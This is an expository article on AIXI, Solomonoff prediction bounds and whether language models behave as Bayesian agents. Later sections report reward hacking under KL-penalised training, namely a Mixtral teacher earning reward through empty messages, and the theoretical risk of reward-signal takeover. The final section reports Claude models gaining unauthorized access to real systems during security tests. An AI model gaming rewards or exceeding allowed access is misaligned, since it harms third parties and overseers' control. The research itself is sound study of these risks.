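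A weaker guarantee would let the deadline depend on the complexity of the world, so that an agent in a K-bit world is within 0.01 of optimal from step f(K) onwards. No computable, increasing function f can guarantee this. Let T = f(1,000,000). A program for the world with this T contains a program for f, the number 1,000,000 and a few rules, perhaps 5,000 bits in all. The guarantee would then require the agent to be within 0.01 of optimal from step f(5,000) onwards, but it still fails at the much later step T.

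### The total error of a Bayesian predictor

Prediction has a better guarantee, because its bound covers the whole lifetime from the first step. Let D(t) be the Kullback-Leibler divergence between the true distribution of the next percept and the agent's prediction, that is, the expected value under μ of the logarithm of μ's probability divided by ξ's. It is zero when the two agree. Adding logarithms multiplies the ratios, so the sum over n steps is the logarithm of a single ratio for the whole string of percepts:

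E[D(1) + … + D(n)] = E[ ln( μ(e | a) / ξ(e | a) ) ] ≤ ln(1/w(μ))

The inequality follows from dominance, because ξ gives every string at least w(μ) times its true probability. The right-hand side does not depend on n, so the total stays finite however long the agent runs and whatever policy it follows.

Suppose the true environment takes 1,000 bits to describe, so that w(μ) = 2^(−1,000). The total is at most 1,000 · ln 2, or about 693 nats (units of information based on the natural logarithm). By Pinsker's inequality, each step at which the agent misjudges the probability of some event by 0.1 or more adds at least 0.02 nats to the total, so the agent can expect at most about 34,657 such steps. If the agent switches to a UTM on which the same environment takes 1,000 more bits, the limits double to about 1,386 nats and 69,315 steps.

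In the invariance theorem, the interpreter's length is a constant in the sense that it does not depend on the data, but it can still be large compared with a lifetime. A forecaster who makes one yes-or-no forecast a day for 80 years makes 29,220 forecasts. A four-kilobyte interpreter adds 32,768 bits to every program, and the bound on wrong guesses then allows the forecaster to be wrong every day.

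A predictor can make that many errors. Suppose every bit of the true sequence is 0. A machine can give 51% of its weight to a sequence that starts with 1, 51% of the remainder to one whose first 1 comes at step 2, and so on for 970 steps. An ordinary universal machine gets the remaining 0.49^970, which corresponds to just under 1,000 extra bits. The predictor expects a 1 at each of the first 970 steps and is wrong every time. Neth (2022), in *A Dilemma for Solomonoff Prediction*, calls machines that make such sequences simple "gruesome", an allusion to a puzzle by the philosopher Nelson Goodman. Neth notes that long-run convergence gives no reason to reject their short-run predictions.

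In 2020, Cohen and Hutter knew of no finite performance bound for agents in general environments except this kind of bound on prediction error.

### Near and distant predictions

The same argument limits the total probability an agent gives to negative rewards when true rewards are never negative. If the agent gives probability α to a negative reward at the next step, the divergence at that step is at least −ln(1 − α), which is at least α. The expected sum of these probabilities over the agent's lifetime is therefore at most ln(1/w(μ)). For a 1,000-bit environment, the expected number of steps on which the agent gives a negative reward a probability of 1% or more is at most 69,315.

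Ebtekar and Cohen prove that the expected sum of alarms about the reward s steps ahead is at most s · ln(1/w(μ)). The factor s arises because forecasts made at neighboring steps overlap. The forecasts can be sorted into s groups so that those within each group don't overlap, and the original bound applies to each group. With s = 459, the limit is about 318,000.

Under a Solomonoff prior, confidence that no reward will ever be negative can converge more slowly than any computable function, an observation Ebtekar and Cohen credit to Cohen and Hutter.

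A copy of the true world that gives its first negative reward at step N is indistinguishable from the true world before that step. If N = 10^100 takes 40 extra bits to describe, the copy's odds relative to the true world stay at about one in a trillion until then. The agent's doubt can fall below this level only after the agent has passed every N that can be described in 40 bits. The largest number that an n-bit program can print grows faster than any computable function of n, so the total doubt shrinks more slowly than any computable function that tends to zero.

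This slow convergence need not do much harm. A doubt of one in a trillion is negligible in most decisions, and discounting further reduces the effect of distant events. With γ = 0.99, everything more than 10,000 steps ahead contributes about 10^(−44) of the value. An agent with a fixed horizon can estimate its own value well even while unsure about the whole future, but an agent whose horizon keeps growing gives more and more weight to the statements on which its confidence converges slowly.

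### How uncomputable AIXI is

All these calculations assume that the agent has ξ's exact probabilities. Leike, partly in joint work with Hutter, determined how hard these quantities are to compute, using a hierarchy of levels. A program can calculate quantities at the first level to any requested precision. Those at the second level, such as the answers of a reflective oracle, are only limit computable, which means that a program's guesses converge to the right value but there is no general way to tell how close a guess is. At the third level, a program needs an oracle that decides which ordinary programs halt, and even then its guesses only converge.

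| Task | Level |
|---|---|
| Probability of a string under Solomonoff's mixture M | Approximable from below, not computable |
| M's prediction of what follows a string, normalized or not | Limit computable, approximable neither from below nor from above |
| The same prediction from programs that print forever | Third level, not limit computable |
| Optimal action in a known computable environment | Limit computable; computable within a tolerance ε |
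| AIXI's action | Third level at most; limit computable within a tolerance ε |

Leike proved only for particular universal machines that the lower bounds in the third row hold and that even an approximate AIXI is not computable.

Prediction is harder than assigning a probability to a string because a prediction is a ratio of two probabilities. As a program refines its estimates of these probabilities, both can only increase, but their ratio can rise or fall. Suppose the program has so far found a probability of 0.001 for the string x followed by 1, and 0.002 for x. It then estimates a probability of 0.5 that 1 comes next. If it finds more programs that print x followed by 0, the probability for x may rise to 0.004, which lowers the estimate to 0.25. Later discoveries may raise it again.

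Ties make it even harder to choose an exactly optimal action. A sufficiently precise calculation can show which of two actions is better even if their values differ by only 10^(−50), but no finite precision can show that the values are exactly equal. An agent that accepts a loss of up to ε can take either action once their values are close enough, which lowers AIXI from the third level to the second.

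Leike describes exact AIXI as not limit computable. The summary of results in his thesis gives a lower bound strong enough to rule out limit computability for optimal policies in semicomputable environments in general, but a weaker bound for AIXI itself. Wyeth and Hutter say more cautiously that AIXI may be as hard as the third level of the arithmetical hierarchy.

Leike argues that any ideal of a perfect agent must be limit computable, since otherwise no program could approximate it. The versions of AIXI that use a reflective oracle meet this standard. Wyeth and Hutter consider this a better result than any shown for AIXI itself, because it gives an algorithm that can return an answer whenever it is interrupted. Leike also constructs a limit-computable, weakly asymptotically optimal agent based on BayesExp.

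That agent's guarantee depends on taking two limits in order, with the computing time for each decision going to infinity first and the number of decisions second. Cutting off each calculation, say after t² operations at step t, gives a computable policy, and some computable environment is adversarial to it forever.

### Neth's dilemma

Neth argues that defenders of Solomonoff prediction answer two familiar objections with replies that do not work together. When critics object that the prior depends on an arbitrary choice of machine, defenders reply that all Solomonoff priors converge to the same predictions as data accumulate. They also point to computable approximations in response to the objection that nobody can compute the prior. According to Neth, however, these approximations need not converge to one another.

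Any two exact Solomonoff priors converge because each gives every event at least a fixed fraction of the probability that the other gives it, so no event has probability zero under one and positive probability under the other. Computable priors can disagree about which events have probability zero. The philosopher Hilary Putnam showed in 1963 that every computable prior gives probability zero to some computable sequence. One can construct such a sequence by repeatedly computing the prior's forecast of the next bit and adding the less likely bit.

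Laplace's rule, for example, predicts that the next bit will be 1 with probability (k+1)/(n+2) after k ones in n bits. Putnam's procedure then produces 0, 1, 0, 1 and so on, if it chooses 0 whenever the forecast is exactly 1/2. Laplace's rule never gives the correct next bit a probability above 1/2, so it gives the infinite sequence probability zero.

A second computable prior might give half its weight to this alternating sequence and half to Laplace's rule. Laplace's rule gives the first ten alternating bits a probability of 1/2,772, so after those bits the second prior gives a 99.96% probability that the alternation will continue. If it continues forever, the two priors never agree, even though both are updated on the same data. Neth cites a theorem by Michael Nielsen and Rush Stewart (2018) that if one prior gives positive probability to something to which the other gives zero probability,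 it also gives positive probability to the two moving towards maximal disagreement. In this example, the second prior initially gives that outcome a probability of at least 50%.

Neither prior is a serious approximation of Solomonoff's, but Neth's argument requires only that an approximation be a computable probability distribution. Two approximations could come from different universal machines, or from different ways of approximating the prior of the same machine. Convergence is therefore no longer guaranteed, though some pairs may still agree.

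One reply is to admit only approximations that rule out the same events. For example, two mixtures over all environments that a program can generate within t³ operations by step t would converge in any such environment, even if they were defined using different machines. Neth answers that all the admitted priors then exclude some computable sequence in advance, which is the sort of assumption Solomonoff's theory was meant to avoid. This answer is decisive against a claim of universality, but a limit on running time may be a reasonable assumption for someone who only needs a usable method.

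Another reply is that the approximations are only tools for calculating the reasoner's beliefs, not the beliefs themselves, so their disagreement doesn't matter. Neth grants that this would solve the problem if a reasoner could hold an uncomputable prior, but finds it plausible that a physical agent can only represent and act on a computable one. A defender could also give up on computation and keep the exact theory as an ideal. Neth then sees little point in approximating it, since no computable approximation preserves the convergence that made the ideal attractive.

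The dilemma is about prediction. For AIXI, the choice of universal Turing machine matters even with unlimited computation, because dogmatic priors can make two versions of AIXI take different actions forever.

### Bounds that hold in finite time

The ln(1/w(μ)) bound has the weakest assumptions of the finite-time results: the true environment must have positive prior weight, and the agent must be able to calculate ξ. However, it limits only errors in predicting percepts on the agent's own path. Bounds on reward need stronger assumptions. Ebtekar and Cohen's bound holds in general environments, but it compares the agent with its mentors because regret against the best policy can grow linearly where traps exist. Sunehag and Hutter's bound for their optimistic agent uses the best policy from the agent's current position as the comparison, but it requires a finite list of deterministic environments.

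The most detailed bounds are for finite-state Markov decision processes. Leike quotes one by Peter Auer and colleagues (2009), in which regret after t steps grows at most in proportion to

d · S · √(A · t)

apart from logarithmic factors. Here the process has S states and offers A actions. Its diameter d is the average number of steps that the fastest policy needs to get from one state to another, for whichever pair of states takes longest. With d = 10, S = 100 and A = 4, and ignoring the constant and the logarithms, this is 2,000√t. It falls below t, and so begins to exclude total failure, after 4 million steps. After 100 million steps, it limits the average regret to 0.2 per step.

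Another bound of this kind limits, with a chosen probability, the number of steps at which an agent is more than ε short of optimal. The best version Leike knew of in 2016, by Lattimore and Hutter, grows with the discount factor γ as 1/(1 − γ)³, so raising γ from 0.9 to 0.99 multiplies the bound by 1,000.

The regret bound is informative only if every state remains reachable. If even one state is a trap, no policy can get from it to the others, so d is infinite and the bound does not limit regret.

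## Tests of the theory's premises in trained systems

The guarantees for Bayesian agents assume that the agent predicts by Bayes' rule and that its prior covers the true environment. Guarantees about reward also assume that the agent explores enough and either can undo its mistakes or has a mentor who prevents them. Developers train language models to predict text, and usually add reinforcement learning on chosen tasks, but they do not train them to satisfy these premises. Only experiments can show how closely the trained models resemble Bayesian agents, and the results differ for each premise.

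### A preference for simple functions

Ebtekar and Cohen consider AIXI a suitable model of advanced AI agents partly because large neural networks also favor simple hypotheses. *Deep neural networks have an inbuilt Occam's razor* (Mingard, Rees and colleagues, 2025) measured this preference in small networks that learn Boolean functions of seven bits. Each function assigns 0 or 1 to each of 128 possible inputs, so there are 2^128 (about 3 × 10^38) such functions.

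A network has a prior over these functions even before training. The prior probability P(f) is the chance that the network computes f when its parameters are random. Kolmogorov complexity is uncomputable, so Mingard and colleagues estimated the complexity K(f) from how well a compression method shortens the list of the function's 128 outputs. For common networks, the prior satisfies

P(f) ≲ 2^(−aK(f) + b)

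with constants a and b. This resembles the weights 2^(−K) in AIXI's prior.

The exact strength of the preference matters because the number of functions with complexity K grows roughly as 2^K. If P(f) falls as 2^(−K), the two effects cancel, so a random network is about as likely to compute a simple function as a complex one. If P(f) falls only as 2^(−0.9K), the functions of complexity 120 are together about 1,000 (2^10) times as likely as those of complexity 20.

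Mingard and colleagues tested this by drawing the initial parameters from a wider distribution, which weakens one type of network's preference for simple functions. The simplest functions were still about 10^25 times as probable as the average function, but there are so many complex functions that together they had most of the probability. The network was trained on 64 of the 128 inputs and tested on the other 64. When the target function was simple, it made many more errors than the standard network. For very complex targets, both did poorly. A learner with no preference, which picks at random among the 2^64 functions that fit the training data, did no better than chance on any target.

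The trained networks also behaved roughly as Bayes' rule predicts. A function that is wrong on 5% of all inputs fits 64 random training examples with probability 0.95^64, or about 4%. If its prior probability is 27 times that of the true function, the two are therefore equally probable once the examples are taken into account. Such calculations matched the distribution of functions found in 1,000 training runs. *Is SGD a Bayesian sampler?* (2020) had earlier reached a similar result for many data sets and network designs.

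This supports the analogy with AIXI only in part. The formula is an upper limit, so it shows that complex functions get little weight, but not that every simple function gets a lot. The error bounds for universal predictors need a lower limit on the weight of the true hypothesis. These experiments also involve no actions, since the network receives the correct label for every training input whatever it guesses. They therefore don't show whether a network, like a dogmatic prior, gives much weight to the possibility that untried actions are punished.

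On the image collections MNIST and CIFAR-10, weakening the preference for simplicity also increased errors, but the networks were too large for the full Bayesian calculation. Mingard and colleagues think much of the recent progress in models such as GPT-4 comes from other biases, which the training method introduces. A preference for simplicity helps only if the data are simple, and *Is SGD a Bayesian sampler?* notes that this preference will probably make predictions worse on more random data.

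### Whether in-context learning follows Bayes' rule

A language model can also learn from examples in its prompt without any change to its parameters. Some researchers have proposed that this in-context learning is approximately Bayesian inference.

Falck, Wang and Holmes (2024), in *Is In-Context Learning in Large Language Models Bayesian?*, tested this on exchangeable data, where the order of the observations carries no information. A Bayesian's forecasts for such data have the martingale property, which means that today's forecast equals the expected value of tomorrow's. After two heads in three coin flips, for example, Laplace's rule gives heads a probability of 3/5. The next forecast will be 4/6 if the coin lands heads and 3/6 if it lands tails, and

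3/5 · 4/6 + 2/5 · 3/6 = 3/5

Falck and colleagues found violations of this property in three experiments and concluded that in-context learning is not Bayesian.

Their conclusion applies to a Bayesian who assumes that order is irrelevant. Solomonoff's predictor makes no such assumption and would fail the same test. After a long sequence alternating between 0 and 1, ending in 1, it expects a 0 and then a 1, so its forecast for a 1 moves predictably from near 0 to near 1. The violations show that the models don't treat exchangeable data as exchangeable, but they don't rule out that the models predict with a mixture over a broader class of hypotheses.

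Chlon, Khamis and colleagues (2025), in *LLMs are Bayesian in Expectation, Not Realization*, traced the effect of order to the way these networks encode a word's position in the text. They propose measuring the size of the violations of the martingale property instead of treating each one as a refutation. The relevant measure is the total Kullback-Leibler (KL) divergence between the Bayesian forecasts and the model's, the same quantity that ln(1/w(μ)) bounds for a universal predictor. A model with a small total can violate the martingale property and still predict almost as well as the Bayesian predictor.

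In simple tasks, language models' errors often come from the prior rather than the updating. *Enough Coin Flips Can Make LLMs Act Bayesian* (2025) tested models on continuing sequences of biased coin flips. The models started with poor estimates and tended to ignore explicit statements of the bias, but they updated on the flips roughly as Bayes' rule requires. *Are LLM Belief Updates Consistent with Bayes' Theorem?* (2025) found that larger and more capable models update more consistently with the rule.

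A bad prior does little lasting harm to a predictor. Suppose a model starts as if it had seen eight heads and two tails. After 100 flips of a fair coin, 50 of them heads, its estimate of the probability of heads has fallen from 0.80 to 58/110, or about 0.53. An agent may never get the data it needs to correct its prior, because it sees only the results of the actions it takes.

*Position* (2026) argues that systems coordinating several AI agents should follow Bayesian principles. It suggests that the test results disagree because the models' training data are so varied and prompt wording matters. Models may be nearly Bayesian in some settings and not in others.

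### Reasoning models and explicit beliefs

More recent models can reason at length before they answer, and they can run code. *From Prompts to Posteriors* (Filbry, Melo and Gal, 2026) examined how much these abilities help in such tests. It first checked whether a model's stated probabilities for future events were consistent. For example, a model is inconsistent if it gives 0.6 and 0.5 to two outcomes, exactly one of which must happen, because it would pay 1.10 for a pair of bets that returns exactly 1.

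They then compared the models' beliefs with exact Bayesian ones in an invented science called ProteinWorld. Each world has fictional protein classes, attributes and experiments with randomly chosen probabilities, so a model can't rely on facts from its training. The model chooses experiments and updates its beliefs about a protein's class. A separate program applies Bayes' rule to the same results, and the KL divergence between its probabilities and the model's measures the model's error. This measure heavily penalizes ruling out a class too early. If the program gives a class a probability of 0.1 and the model gives it 0, which the test replaces with one in a million, that class alone adds about 1.15 nats to the divergence.

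Without reasoning, the models generally violated Bayes' rule. Modern reasoning models calculated the exact answer where a formula exists and stayed consistent over ten or more observations. With code, they also closely approximated answers that have no exact formula. As of October 2026, then, a language model with suitable tools can do Bayesian updating when someone asks it to and states the problem precisely.

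The experimenters supply the prior and a complete list of classes in ProteinWorld, so its results don't show that the model's own prior covers the truth. Filbry and colleagues also used the game Twenty Questions, in which a player identifies an unknown animal from yes-or-no answers. A model can't list a probability for every animal, so it keeps a short list of candidates and adds new ones as the game goes on. Strict Bayesian updating doesn't allow this, because a hypothesis with probability zero stays at zero. Adding candidates protects the model against a bad initial list, but the theorems about Bayesian agents don't cover agents that do this.

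In Mingard and colleagues' Boolean task, the network can represent every function, so its prior covers the true function. But coverage alone gives no useful guarantee, because the bound for a function with a prior weight of 2^(−128) is 128 wrong guesses, and the task has only 128 inputs.

The premise is even harder to check when a system predicts its own future reward. Kim and Lee note that practical reinforcement learning mostly learns action values or a policy directly, without building a model of the environment. The correct values then depend on the system's own later actions, as they do for AIQI, but a trained network has no reflective oracle to ensure that its prior covers those values.

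### How much language models explore

Updating correctly on evidence and seeking out useful evidence are separate abilities. Bandit tasks test the second well because their only difficulty is choosing between the best arm so far and arms that might be better. *Can large language models explore in-context?* (2024) introduced a widely used design in which the prompt describes the arms and lists all past choices and rewards. According to later work, its main finding is that robust exploration is rare.

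*LLMs are Greedy Agents* (Schmied, Bornschein and colleagues, 2025) studied the reasons for greedy behavior in Google's Gemma 2 models with 2, 9 and 27 billion parameters. Each model played 64 bandits for 50 steps, and the researchers counted how many arms it tried at least once.

| Setting | Share of arms tried |
|---|---|
| 10 arms, no written reasoning, all sizes | about 25% |
| 10 arms, with reasoning, 2 billion parameters | 40% |
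| 10 arms, with reasoning, 9 or 27 billion parameters | 65% |
| 20 arms, largest models | 45% |

The models mostly stopped trying new arms after about ten steps and stayed with the best one they had found. They did much better than random choice but clearly worse than UCB, a standard algorithm that adds a bonus to the average reward of each arm it has rarely tried.

The smallest model also tended to copy. When one action appeared many times in its prompt, it chose that action 96% of the time, even if the reward was low. The largest model did so only 14% of the time, but was greedy instead. The models also often failed to act on their written reasoning, which was correct in 87% of cases. Even when it was correct, 64% of their actions were greedy.

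*OdysseyArena* (2026) found similar problems in more complex tasks, where the agent has to discover the rules over long interactions. It analyzed 47 failures of Gemini 3 Pro Preview. In 38 of them, the model settled on a poor strategy without testing alternatives systematically. Memory problems contributed to 27 failures and repeated invalid actions to 13, and many failures had more than one cause. The analysis covers only failures, so it does not show how often poor exploration prevents success. *Failing to Explore* (2026) introduced three adjustable tasks to measure exploration under a fixed budget of interactions.

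*LLM sequential decision making under uncertainty in biochemical domains* (2026) compared what reasoning models wrote with what they did. The models mentioned exploration in 92% of their reasoning traces. But a stronger stated intention to explore was not associated with rarer or more novel choices, and was only weakly associated with covering more of the possibilities. When the researchers gave the models a tool that estimates uncertainty, all three relationships became positive. This suggests that the main obstacle was the lack of a usable estimate of where they were uncertain, rather than unwillingness to explore.

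### What training does to exploration

Schmied and colleagues also used reinforcement learning to train the models on the models' own written reasoning, with the bandit's rewards as the signal. The models then explored more and acted on their correct reasoning more often, though their exploration remained suboptimal. Giving the models examples from an expert algorithm and more room to reason also helped. *Do Multi-Agent LLMs Explore Each Other?* (2026) cites a 2025 benchmark in which models likewise improved with fine-tuning and with explicit algorithmic support.

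*When Greedy Wins* (2025) compared training on examples with reinforcement learning, which used rewards including one based on regret and one for imitating an algorithm such as UCB. The resulting policies also worked well in tasks six times as long as those in training, but the study reports that a bias towards exploitation emerged in this kind of training.

Training on ordinary tasks can reduce exploration. *Look Before You Leap* (2026) placed models in three environments for up to 100 steps and measured the share of predefined discoveries they made. Their only task was to gather useful information. Qwen3-4B, a small open model, averaged 28.5% before reinforcement learning that rewarded task success and 18.8% afterward.

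These results are compatible. In a bandit with 50 steps, finding a better arm early increases the total reward, so training favors exploration. If a model can usually complete its training tasks with a familiar routine, exploring only takes time. A model therefore learns to explore as much as its training tasks reward, which may be too much or too little for a new task.

### Comparison with the Bayesian failure

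Like AIXI, a language model that stops exploring too soon gets no data that would correct it. Orseau's agent stops because it has correctly calculated that exploring wouldn't increase its expected reward, but the language models in these experiments often stop for other reasons.

Leaving some arms untried is not itself an error. Suppose each arm always pays the same amount, drawn uniformly between 0 and 1, and the best arm so far pays 0.8. Trying a new arm gives 0.5 on average at the next step. Afterwards the agent can use the better of the two arms, which gives 0.82 on average. With 40 steps left, trying one more arm is worth

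0.5 + 39 · 0.82 = 32.48

against 32 for staying. With 10 steps left it is worth 7.88, against 8 for staying. A Bayes-optimal agent therefore tries new arms early and stops later. The arms in Schmied and colleagues' experiment had noisy rewards, so these numbers do not apply to it directly, but the models' comparison with UCB suggests that they stopped too early.

Even a strange pattern of choices can't prove that an agent is not Bayesian, because a suitable dogmatic prior makes any computable policy optimal, including one that copies the most frequent action in its prompt. Showing that the choices have a different cause requires evidence beyond the actions themselves. One piece of evidence is the gap between correct reasoning and greedy action, since a Bayes-optimal agent always takes the action it calculates to be best. Another is that training on ordinary tasks reduced exploration even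 when the models had been told only to explore. This evidence is imperfect, since a model's written reasoning may not reflect what determines its choice.

Better reasoning, a tool for estimating uncertainty, or training on bandits may correct a model that miscalculates or doesn't act on its calculations. Orseau's agent already calculates perfectly, so it needs a rule that makes it explore even when it estimates that exploring isn't worthwhile.

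### Keeping a trained agent close to a trusted policy

Another theorem about universal priors is relevant to a method developers often use to train language models. They first train a network to predict human text, which gives a base model, and then use reinforcement learning to increase a reward, with a penalty for moving away from the base model. The penalty is usually based on the KL divergence of the trained policy π from the base policy π₀, written KL(π ‖ π₀) and averaged over the text that π produces. If the base model would produce a certain answer once in 1,000 cases, a policy that always produces it has a KL divergence of ln 1,000, or about 6.9 nats.

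Korbak, Perez and Buckley (2022), in *RL with KL penalties is better viewed as Bayesian inference*, showed that the best policy under this penalty has the form of a Bayesian update, with the base model as the prior and the reward r as the evidence:

π(x) = π₀(x) · exp(r(x)/λ) / Z

Here x is a text that the model might produce, λ is the penalty's strength, and Z makes the probabilities add up to 1. Suppose the base model gives one answer a probability of one in a million, and that answer has reward 1 while all others have reward 0. The trained model gives it a probability of about 2% with λ = 0.1 and 99.8% with λ = 0.05. Only an answer with a base probability of exactly zero is impossible at every λ.

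Cohen, Bengio and colleagues argue in *RL, But Don't Do Anything I Wouldn't Do* (2024; conference version 2025) that this is a serious weakness if the base model is a Bayesian imitator. Developers trust the people whose behavior the model learned from, and hope that a policy close to the model is also close to those people. KL divergence doesn't guarantee this, because it doesn't behave like ordinary distance. Suppose the trusted people never take some action, and their imitator takes it with probability 0.005. The people's divergence from the imitator is only about 0.005 nats. An agent that copies the imitator exactly has zero divergence from it but infinite divergence from the people, because it sometimes does what they never do.

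A Bayesian imitator can't avoid such errors in new situations, because its data don't show what people would do there. It must give some probability to many actions that people would reject, and a reward-seeking agent can pick out those actions and make them likely.

### The theorem about new situations

In Cohen and colleagues' formal model, trusted people choose the first actions, and the imitator ξ is a Solomonoff mixture that predicts how the sequence continues. The same kind of mixture predicts the observations. The agent maximizes a utility U, such as the sum of its rewards, over a fixed number of steps. Let E be an event that a program can recognize from the history h and that has just happened for the first time. Then for every target v below the highest attainable expected utility, there is a policy π that achieves more than v and satisfies

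KL(π ‖ ξ) < d + K(U) + K(E) + K(v · ξ(h)) bits

where ξ(h) is the mixture's probability for the history so far and d is a constant. Cohen and colleagues describe d as small, since it only has to cover code for a search, Bayes' rule and a few conditions.

The proof gives every hypothesis about the people a twin:

1. For each hypothesis ν, the twin ν′ predicts the same actions as ν until E has happened. From then on, it predicts the actions of a program that searches for a policy worth more than v.
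2. The twin's program is longer than that of ν by at most Δ bits, where Δ is the sum on the right-hand side above. Its prior weight is therefore at least 2^(−Δ) times that of ν.
3. Until E happens, both make identical predictions, so no amount of data about people's behavior changes their relative weights.
4. When E happens, the twins together hold at least a share 2^(−Δ) of the posterior. The imitator therefore gives any sequence of later actions at least 2^(−Δ) times the probability that the searching policy gives it, and the KL divergence is at most Δ bits.

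The argument resembles the one for dogmatic priors, but the hypotheses concern a person's behavior instead of the environment's. It works even if the imitator assigns a low probability to a change of behavior. If Δ is 20, that probability may be about one in a million. Reinforcement learning can make the change certain with a one-time increase of about 14 nats in the KL divergence from the imitator. After the agent has followed the new policy for a while, the imitator assigns a high probability to its continuing, so continuing adds very little divergence.

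The term K(v · ξ(h)) can be small even when ξ(h), the probability of a long history, is tiny, because we can choose any v below the maximum that makes the product easy to describe. If ξ(h) is around 2^(−1,000,000), it takes about 20 bits to specify the size of the product and about 7 more to bring v within 1% of the maximum.

If the total bound is 400 bits, it averages 0.0004 bits per action over a million actions, so a limit that looks strict for each action could still permit the change. The agent can also imitate people, using almost none of the 400 bits, until an unprecedented event occurs, and then use all the rest.

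More training data does little to prevent this. It makes simple unprecedented events rarer, but Cohen and colleagues prove that the complexity of the simplest unprecedented event still to come grows more slowly than any computable function that tends to infinity. For example, the event "step T has arrived" is always new when it happens, and some very large numbers T have short descriptions.

The theorem shows that a harmful policy can satisfy the constraint, but it doesn't show that training will find that policy. The danger also depends on the assumption, which Cohen and colleagues support with earlier work, that nearly maximal reward would require bad behavior, such as taking control of the reward signal. It also requires a KL budget larger than the bound. A strict enough limit over the agent's whole lifetime would exclude the policy but leave little room for improvement over the imitator.

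Replacing KL divergence with total variation distance, the largest difference between the probabilities that two policies give to any event, would make things worse. Moving 1% of the probability to a new action then adds 0.01 to the distance, even if the base policy never takes that action. Cohen and colleagues prove that, under such a limit, only the actions with the highest expected utility become more likely, even if the base policy is a perfect copy of the trusted one.

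### A teacher who learns to say nothing

Cohen and colleagues tested part of this argument with Mixtral-8x7B, a language model they described in 2024 as nearly state of the art. The trained agent played a teacher, and the unmodified Mixtral base model played the student. After each student reply, a separate program rated how positive the reply sounded, and the agent received this rating, between 0 and 1, as its reward. Each conversation lasted 256 tokens (words or parts of words).

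Mixtral was also the base policy for the agent. A fixed penalty had been hard to adjust, so the researchers built a policy that could not exceed a total KL budget of 10 or 20 nats per conversation. They ran three experiments with the 20-nat budget and four with the 10-nat budget, and discarded one of the four because its agent learned to earn much less reward than the others.

With a budget of 20 nats, the agent learned to send empty messages. The student then tended to send empty replies, which count as neutral and earn a reward of 0.5. The agent used much of its budget on the first few empty messages, after which Mixtral itself predicted more of them, so continuing used little more of the budget. The agent also switched from double to single line spacing, which fitted more replies, and therefore more rewards, into the conversation. With 10 nats, it moved towards the same behavior but could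 not fully adopt it.

More freedom to pursue the reward made the teacher worse. GPT-3.5-turbo, acting as a judge, chose the base model's conversations over the 10-nat agent's in 84.7% of comparisons and over the 20-nat agent's in 88.7%. It chose the 10-nat agent's conversations over the 20-nat agent's in 82.3%.

A budget of 10 nats allows an agent to always do something that the base model does in one of every 22,000 or so (e^10) conversations. Cohen and colleagues think it implausible that even one in 22,000 real conversations has a teacher who repeatedly answers a student with silence. They therefore infer that the agent was farther from human behavior than from the model of it, as the theory predicts.

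They also doubled the length of the conversations without changing the total budget, which halved the average divergence per token. Empty messages remained about as frequent with a budget of 10 nats and became more frequent with 20. A limit on the total divergence is therefore more informative than a limit on the average per token.

The experiment supports the mechanism but does not confirm the theorem. Mixtral is not an explicitly Bayesian imitator, and Cohen and colleagues wrote that both it and their training method were too weak to show the predicted failure exactly. In the theorem, the policy is simple because a short program can search for high reward. In the experiment, silence was simple for unrelated reasons and happened to earn a good reward. The resulting behavior was also condescending rather than catastrophic. Models have become much more capable since 2024, so the caveat about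 weakness is out of date, but the Mixtral experiment can't show how newer models would behave.

### An imitator that admits what it does not know

Cohen and colleagues propose a different base policy, a pessimistic imitator that Cohen, Hutter and Neel Nanda developed in 2022. It ranks its models of the trusted person by posterior weight and keeps each model whose weight is at least a fraction α of the combined weight of that model and all models ranked above it. The imitator then gives each action the lowest probability that any of the kept models gives it. If these probabilities add up to less than 1, the imitator asks for help with probability equal to the shortfall.

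Suppose three models have weights 0.6, 0.3 and 0.1, and α is 0.2. The third model drops out because 0.1 is less than 0.2 · 1.

| | Action A | Action B | Action C |
|---|---|---|---|
| Model 1 (weight 0.6) | 0.7 | 0.3 | 0 |
| Model 2 (weight 0.3) | 0.5 | 0.4 | 0.1 |
| Model 3 (weight 0.1) | 0 | 0 | 1 |
| Bayesian imitator | 0.57 | 0.30 | 0.13 |
| Pessimistic imitator | 0.5 | 0.3 | 0 |

The pessimistic imitator asks for help with probability 0.2. It excludes action C because one plausible model assigns zero probability to the person taking it. The Bayesian imitator gives C a probability of 0.13, which training could then increase.

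If the true model of the person is in the set, the imitator never gives an action more probability than the person does. The divergence from the imitator is then at least as large as the divergence from the person, so limiting divergence from the imitator also limits divergence from the person. An action that the person would never take stays impossible. The true model remains in the set forever with probability at least 1 − δ if α is below δ times the model's prior weight. For a true model that takes 1,000 bits to describe and a 99% guarantee, this bound on α is about 10^(−303).

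With such a small α, the set initially contains a vast number of models, and the imitator may have to ask for help very often. The cubes of its probabilities of asking have a finite sum over time, so the probability tends to zero, but the number of requests can still be unlimited. If the probability at step t were t^(−0.4), for example, the imitator would ask about 6,600 times in the first million steps and would keep asking indefinitely.

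This agent stays near demonstrated behavior throughout its life, unlike the mentor-based agents that maximize reward on most steps. Cohen and colleagues acknowledge that this could limit superhuman performance. They also know of no practical way to compute the pessimistic imitator. Replacing the set with several networks might be a step forward, but they are reluctant to rely on this where a catastrophe is possible without a strong argument that the networks cover every relevant possibility.

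### Mistakes on real systems

Most of the experiments above end after a fixed number of steps, and the next run starts afresh, so a model that pulls a bad arm or annoys a simulated student does no lasting damage. Training environments generally reset too, so a model can learn from them that exploring does little harm, which may not hold once it is deployed.

In September 2026, Anthropic, which develops the Claude models, published an assessment of four incidents in which its models gained unauthorized access to other organizations' systems. The models were taking part in cybersecurity tests and had been told that they were in a simulation without internet access, but a configuration error had left them connected. Anthropic found that the models tended to misread or disregard evidence that the systems were real, and were willing to risk harm in order to complete their task.

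The incidents illustrate what can happen when a system wrongly treats its actions as having no lasting consequences, but they are not instances of any theorem about exploration. The models were pursuing an assigned goal, not trying every possible plan, and they had evidence about their situation that an agent in the Heaven or Hell problem lacks. Their actions also harmed other people and did not trap the models in a state of low reward.

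The model's mistaken belief that it was in a simulation may not fully explain its behavior either. When Anthropic replayed the most serious incident with clearer signs that the systems were real, the model acknowledged a greater risk of harm but mostly continued, and stopped only when the evidence was unambiguous. Even a sincere belief would not have justified the risk, because a small chance of serious real harm can outweigh a likely small gain. An agent weighs that harm only if its objective includes harm to others.

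Newer Claude models took harmful actions less often in a reconstruction of the same incident, but still at rates that Anthropic considers concerning. The models took these actions only after correctly stating that the setting was simulated, so Anthropic is cautious about what the result implies for real systems.
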